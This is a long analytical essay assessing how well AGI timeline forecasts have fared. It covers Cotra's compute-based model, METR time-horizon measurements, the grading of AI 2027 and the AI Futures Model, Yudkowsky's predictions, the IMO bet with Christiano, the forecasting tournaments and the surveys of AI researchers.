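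The same record also supports Yudkowsky. The input that failed represents how quickly people learn to build AI, which he said nobody could graph. The inputs that held up, spending and the price of computation, had long histories to extrapolate from. Moravec's forecast had the same strength and weakness.

A careful forecaster in 2020 would have struggled to arrive at 3.0, since Cotra's main source implied 1.7 and the only other review she knew of implied between 1.3 and 1.9. But she could have entered a wide range instead of a single number, as Hobbhahn later recommended, which would have given early dates more weight in the forecast. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the central date deserved little trust, but it doesn't support discarding the model, because a modeller could have represented the ignorance he described in it.

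It is also hard to say how far events have supported the models' structure. Analysts calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement remains after they account for extra computation, so they can later describe many inventions as a multiplier, including some that would have looked like a new paradigm beforehand. Crox warned that better algorithms might not behave like a multiplier at all. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

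Hindsight affects which inputs people correct. By 2026, Alexander knew that many forecasters expected AGI around 2030, so a correction that produced 2030 looked right. He notes that the result "matches the current vibes", which means it agrees with other forecasters. They had seen much of the same data, and by November some of them had moved to 2027.

One commenter on the retrospective raised the more serious possibility that social pressure may have made a date around 2050 seem reasonable, so that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. The commenter noted that she later moved her date in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking with people, not to events. Someone replied that she had only one real study of algorithmic progress to work from, and so had little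 freedom to choose. The first commenter answered that the 2022 update in which she moved her median to 2040 lists about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. So she could reasonably have set other inputs differently in 2020.

This makes Alexander's corrected forecast weaker evidence than a correct forecast from 2020 would have been, because nobody knows what else Cotra would have changed if her model had given 2032. It doesn't show that she chose her inputs to suit the date, and the commenter admitted that this suspicion is hard to disprove.

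The record of older models of the same kind is also inconclusive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec moved his date from 2010 to 2040, and in about 2000 Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. If AGI arrives before 2030, Kurzweil's and Legg's much simpler models will have been more accurate than Cotra's. But similar methods have produced dates of 2010, the late 2020s, 2040 and 2050, so one success would be weak evidence for the method.

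### Measuring progress with time horizons

People need a measure of progress they can track from year to year to check what a model implied about the years before AGI. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR reports it at 50% and at 80%, and the AI 2027 timelines model used the 80% version.

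METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do any two hours of a professional's work. METR times people who are new to the task, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

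METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. On the new set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one (METR 2026). That same month Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

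METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By March, less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra considered it much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours at the end of the year, so this limit is near the bottom of the range she had expected.

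Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size shifts a forecast by about five months, which matters little over decades but a lot over a year or two.

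Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with task length. Tasks of about 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks of about 2 minutes. An AI's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extrapolate the doubling time assume that later doublings will be about as hard as earlier ones, which did not hold across these task lengths.

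The bigger uncertainty is how performance on these tasks relates to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original AI 2027 forecast were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. If horizons on real work grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would put them about 22 months behind the extrapolation. Naam reports that the gap is widening, so the true delay could be longer.

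METR's own November update points to a similar weakness. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

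### Grading AI 2027

The authors of *AI 2027* filled their scenario with predictions that people could check, and they have graded many of them. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a grade of 100% means that progress kept pace with the scenario, and 50% means that it went half as fast. Progress in 2025 scored about 65% overall:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%.
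- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.

The overall grade depends on how the authors combine the predictions. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concern computation, so the authors averaged by category instead. The grade for time horizons depends even more on which forecast they are compared with. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the widely shared graph, which the model hadn't produced.

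In their August update, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. They also judged that the scenario was wrong to have the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together and make computation a high priority in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues were grading their own predictions, so the grades deserve some caution. But they published their spreadsheet, and the predictions are specific enough that other people can see where the scenario went wrong without waiting for its main event.

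### The AI Futures Model in 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The project's forecasters then moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. Their forecasts cover two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human programmers to do so. The second and harder one is a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all the company's human researchers.

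| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 | The new model |
| April | He moves it to mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and a lower threshold |
| August | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Small changes, with new ways to estimate the date of the automated coder |
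| November | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic |

Part of the April change came from personal judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, they considered this threshold a huge weakness of the method, since nobody knew what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

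They therefore preferred a new method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

> months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today and U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U, and five months for the doubling time, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. His evidence for today's uplift ranged from 1.04 in a METR study, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The wait would be 13 months with an uplift of 4 and 44 months with 1.04. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple version's result before he chose his.

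Kokotajlo noticed that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

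By this measure, progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which had looked too fast in both earlier gradings. Most of the forecasters' simple extrapolations put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, the closest of their milestones to AGI, would arrive before 2028. The superhuman researcher forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

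If METR's estimate is right, the August model failed badly on a question only three months ahead. But METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would have been much less surprising under the August model. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can change the AI Futures Model's inputs, but they can't check the evidence that moved the forecast most, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

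METR's estimate and Naam's figures can both be right, since AI could speed up research by doing many short, checkable pieces of it while still failing at long, messy projects. But a superhuman AI researcher would also have to choose research directions and judge ambiguous results, and AI was weaker at that kind of work in the November tests. The extrapolations to 2027 assume that AI will overcome this weakness within about a year.

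The date AGI arrives will also show how many of Cotra's inputs were wrong. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will rise from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³⁰ in 2027. AGI in 2027 would then mean that, besides her error about algorithms, her medium-horizon requirement was more than four orders of magnitude too high. AGI in the early 2030s would mean that the requirement was about right.

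## How forecasts made by judgement have fared against events

Analysts can check the inputs of Cotra's model against later measurements. A forecast made by judgement has no such inputs, so they can assess it only by comparing the forecaster's recorded predictions with events. Yudkowsky has made several such predictions since 1999, few of them with a probability.

### Dates from 1999 to 2001

In September 1999, someone on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky, then nineteen, where he got his figure of 2020 for advanced AI. He replied that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and added that he would like to have it done by 2005 (Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: Singularity?*).

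Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed 2010 as the target for building an AI that could improve itself, though he preferred 2005. He said outright that 2010 was not the most likely date, so it should not be read as a forecast. He chose it as a deadline because he feared that someone would destroy the world with nanotechnology first, but he thought it equally possible that both fields would develop more slowly.

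He grew more optimistic after co-founding the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in July 2000. He added a note to the plan saying that building such an AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and that the institute had compressed the schedule. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected some of Yudkowsky's predictions from this period in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). One, from 2001, was that the institute's AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". This was a forecast rather than a target, and the whole range has passed without it coming true. Yudkowsky had also guessed in 1999 that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and it did not.

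In 2001 Yudkowsky was predicting when his own team would finish its project, so he was in the same position as the students who underestimated how long their theses would take. His miss is therefore weaker evidence of how he would judge other people's progress. By 2021 he thought the right answer in 1999 had been "I don't know".

### What Yudkowsky expected of deep learning in 2021

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* contains two technical guesses that later events bear on. The first is Yudkowsky's suspicion that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size, would level off and probably end up behaving as a GPT-4 might, but not much better.

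Nobody has run that experiment. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable values, and Cotra's central figure was 300 trillion, about 1,700 times as many. Developers also added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers succeed, and let models use more computation while answering. Someone judging the forecasts leniently could therefore say that the exact GPT design did need additions. But the resulting systems are closely related to GPT-3 and far more capable than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky, who had called something fairly close to GPT a strong contender.

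Yudkowsky may have been nearer to that position than the dialogue suggests. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports a private remark in which he said that a later GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to AI that threatens humanity's existence. The remark is second-hand, and "a few other things" could cover almost any invention. In a published conversation about whether GPT-3 counted against his views (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a rival view he associated with Christiano and with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

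The second guess concerned mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a neural network into parts and uses only a few of them on each piece of input. Yudkowsky wrote that it was not his main expectation that the technique would go anywhere. It has since become common in leading models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion adjustable values but uses only 37 billion of them on each token (a word or part of a word).

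He was wrong to doubt that mixture-of-experts would work, but he had mentioned it only to illustrate his argument that over thirty years researchers would find cheaper ways to train AI than the one whose cost Cotra had estimated. Its success supports that argument better than he expected.

He also wrote that he would not have drawn attention to the technique if he had thought it promising, because he didn't want to make AGI arrive sooner. This makes his forecasts harder to score. If he keeps quiet about the technical ideas he believes in, his public record will contain more misses than his private one, and nobody can give him credit for forecasts he kept private.

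Yudkowsky's lean towards a date "well before 2050" has done better than either guess. As Alexander describes it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the reasoning was that either deep learning would lead to AGI fairly soon, or it would take until the 2050s and researchers would probably find something better before then. Alexander thinks events have followed the first route, and that the argument for earlier dates was "basically on the mark". The argument is a good one because it did not depend on knowing which route AI would take, so Yudkowsky could doubt that GPT would scale and still expect Cotra's date to be too late.

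How much credit he deserves depends on numbers he did not give. Medians of 2030 and 2045 both fall before 2050, but they would score very differently if AGI arrived in 2028. The closest the dialogue comes to a number is a remark that if the world ends while gradient descent is still the method, it will probably end before "say 2040(???)" (question marks in the original). The only other number is the half-serious even odds on 2030 that he gave Caplan.

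Yudkowsky's later remarks are no easier to score. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued from a graph of effective compute that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Yudkowsky agreed, according to an article on Portside, but only because "we are too ignorant to rule it out". Someone could say this while thinking the probability was 5% or 40%, so whether or not AGI arrives by 2027, the outcome won't prove him wrong.

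### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecast came out of an argument with Christiano in November 2021. They wanted a question on which they disagreed and that events would settle within a few years, and they found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022):

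- The event was that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025.
- Christiano gave this 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.
- Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem of the contest in one of those years. Yudkowsky did not give a number for this.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on whether an AI would win gold. Christiano proposed that if one did, Yudkowsky should get "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning that observers who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. The factor of two is the ratio of Yudkowsky's 16% forecast to Christiano's 8%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only about 1.1, the ratio of the 92% and 84% probabilities they gave that outcome.

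The terms left some room for dispute. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano wrote in a comment on a prediction market about the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he wanted to count only systems built before the contest. The difference did not matter, because in July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

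*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who announced that the system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei emphasised that it was a general reasoning model and that OpenAI had not relied on narrow methods made for the task. The result favoured Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, but it is also further evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-like models would level off.

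Christiano's other forecast held up, since neither system solved problem 6 in 2025. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 the year before, but it took up to three days to solve some of the problems. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest instead in years when it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, and the system did not solve problem 3.

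He had also foreseen how AI might win a gold medal. He explained in the comments that he thought gold was more likely than solving the hardest problem mainly because four contests gave AI four chances at an unusually favourable set of problems. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that something like this had happened, since the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then. If so, the medal was weak evidence of how fast AI was improving. It still settled the forecast, because neither man had required the problems to be hard.

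Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but both thought the event unlikely. A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 1.6 bits more than Yudkowsky, a bigger margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano. Some people in the same discussion were closer. One commenter gave 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. The prediction market stood at 58% early on, until a trader who thought this far too high bet it down to 40%.

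Christiano warned beforehand that the question had little to do with his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, and called it a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. They mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed likelier to him in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but those questions might stay open until very late. Christiano also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could risk a surprising prediction too, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

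### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel wrote his 2022 essay because he thought people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk from AI, which by then was close to certain doom. Most of the essay is about that risk, but its examples include the early dates and another forecast about how AGI would arrive. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and little computing power to write an AI, which would then rewrite its own code and rapidly become far more powerful. Garfinkel thinks the decade before his essay counts heavily against this, because progress needed huge amounts of computation and data.

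The forecast that AGI would come out of a basement has not strictly failed, since that could in principle still happen. But someone who made it in 2008 would not have expected companies to already be earning billions of dollars a year from AI by 2025, as they were. Hanson, who stressed content and computation, was closer on this point. Garfinkel faults him, though, for praising Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

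Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He concluded that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

Richard Ngo, the researcher who had questioned Yudkowsky about GPT-3, strongly disagreed. He thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records often have them because they never made a large claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but recommended correcting for this and still giving his views a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind some project and other researchers give them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces a blend of about 20%. This is twice the estimate that ignores him, and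 Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the differences are often far larger than that. Work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity is worth little if AI will kill everyone anyway. Someone who gives AI a 99.99% chance of doing so should value that work at a ten-thousandth of its usual worth, while someone who gives it less than 50% should value it at more than half.

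Ngo and Shah were partly arguing about different uses of a forecaster. Yudkowsky took AGI seriously decades before most people did, so someone who wants to know which ideas deserve attention can learn a lot from him. But recognizing an idea early doesn't make someone good at estimating dates. Garfinkel made the same point in a comment after the discussion, arguing that the first person to take a theory seriously may have had good evidence, or may have been more willing than others to be confident without it.

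In the comment Garfinkel also admitted that his main conclusion needed more support than he had given it. He had not weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's head start on the subject, or explained that he had come across them while reading old documents about the history of the field. He stood by the claim that the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay, and he replied that few people of that age start an organisation based on a school essay.

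For AGI dates, the direction of Yudkowsky's errors matters more than how dramatic they were. His early forecasts put AI and nanotechnology much too soon. In 2021, he expected too little of scaled-up language models and mixture-of-experts, and even his 16% for the Olympiad looks low. At least on these questions, he had moved from expecting too much to expecting too little. Readers could correct for errors that always ran in the same direction, as Ngo suggests, but anyone who adjusted for Yudkowsky's early errors would have made the later ones worse.

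### Other people's dates

Yudkowsky's early misses were ordinary for the field. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single median date for comparison. The dates varied widely, and experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on this question.

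They also tested two popular beliefs about such predictions. They found no evidence that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it, but they did find evidence for the belief that predictions always put AI 15 to 25 years away. This resembles Platt's thirty-year rule, which Yudkowsky used against Cotra, but with a shorter interval. Cotra's median fits Platt's rule but falls outside the most common range in the data.

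The verdict on a forecaster can depend heavily on which of their statements is judged. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. If that was a forecast, it expired in 2023. But he also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that the thirty years was a joking reference to Platt, and thought the range should count as Vinge's real prediction. That range is still open, and it looks much better now than when Armstrong and Sotala were writing.

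Experts' forecasts did not differ from other people's, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, since nobody had received feedback on a predicted date. This is weaker evidence about forecasters today, because forecasters in 1970 had no systems that could do general intellectual work at any level, while those in 2026 can watch such systems improve from month to month. The pattern of predicting AGI a constant number of years ahead has also broken down, at least for some forecasters. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, and they have moved their predicted dates earlier.

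### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered a better sample of judgement in 2022, when it asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists to forecast risks to humanity. They worked over several months, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. Most of the questions were about the distant future, but some concerned AI test results that would be known by 2025. The institute later published the probability that each group had put on the progress that actually occurred:

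| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

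Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median year for the Olympiad medal was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. Christiano's 8% was close to the specialists' probability, and Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' probability.

This counts against settling disputes about AI by asking people with good general forecasting records. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on world politics and economics, where it is usually right to expect little change in a year. That expectation works badly for a quantity that is growing exponentially. Some knowledge of AI evidently helped, whereas Armstrong and Sotala found no advantage for specialists in their older data.

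AI improved faster than people expected, though, and that one surprise was enough to cause all four misses, so they are not independent failures. Across the short-range questions on every subject, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. The short-range scores therefore do not show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

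### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people. In one wording, they ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, they ask when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, so that people could fully automate all work.

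| Year of survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task or, in a second version of the question, every occupation. Both versions were about what machines could do, regardless of whether employers had adopted them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the date from the second version was 69 years later. Perhaps people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or a judge and think of everything that might stand in the way. Whatever the reason, the researchers cannot have had a firm date in mind if a change of wording could move it that far.

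The answers were also unstable over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the median date for AI that could do every task moved 13 years earlier. A large revision after surprising news is reasonable, but it also suggests that the earlier median rested on little evidence. Some of the shorter-range answers can now be checked. In 2016, the researchers' median date for an AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and language models could do that by about 2023.

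Changing the growth rates in Cotra's model can also move its date by decades, but a reader can see which number changed. A survey respondent who answers 2047 to one question and 2116 to another has no such number to explain the difference.

### Treating the date as the harder question

Yudkowsky responds to this record by putting little weight on dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says that people in 1988 could predict that someone would eventually build AGI, but that it was far harder to say when. They could predict AGI because researchers kept working on the problem and human brains prove that it has a solution. Similarly, a chess spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing how many moves it will take.

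He and Nate Soares apply the same distinction in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI announced as an attempt to warn the widest possible audience. They consider the outcome of building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods easy to predict, but its arrival date hard to predict. Their case for stopping its development therefore does not depend on a timeline, and a reader who expects superintelligence in 2050 could accept it as readily as one who expects it in 2028.

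This is consistent with how little success anyone has had with dates, and a forecaster who knows that he cannot answer a question is right to say so. But it also means that Yudkowsky's most confident claim is about a subject on which he has no record. The chess spectator can draw on many games between grandmasters and beginners, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no earlier cases in which Yudkowsky's forecast proved right or wrong.

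### Direction, calibration and checkability

Yudkowsky departed from Cotra's median in what now looks like the right direction, but he gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The superforecasters gave probabilities and had been well calibrated on other subjects, but they were much too cautious about AI. *AI 2027* made predictions that anyone could check. The 2025 grades from AI Futures Project show that progress was slower than predicted, but the predictions were closer to the actual speed of AI than those of most people with better general records.

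Direction is the easiest of these to get right by luck, because there are only two possibilities. Anyone who thought in 2021 that 2050 was too late a date for AGI gets the same credit for direction as Yudkowsky, however well or badly they reasoned.

Calibration takes many forecasts to establish, and the Olympiad question shows how many. Suppose that events of that kind really do happen 16% of the time. On average, each question then favours a forecaster who says 16% over one who says 8% by

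> 0.16 × log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 0.05 bits

The average is small because most such events don't happen, and each time one doesn't, that favours the lower probability only slightly. Making the better forecaster twenty times as credible as the other takes about 4.3 bits, or nearly ninety independent questions at this rate. Yudkowsky and Christiano both looked for questions but agreed on only one.
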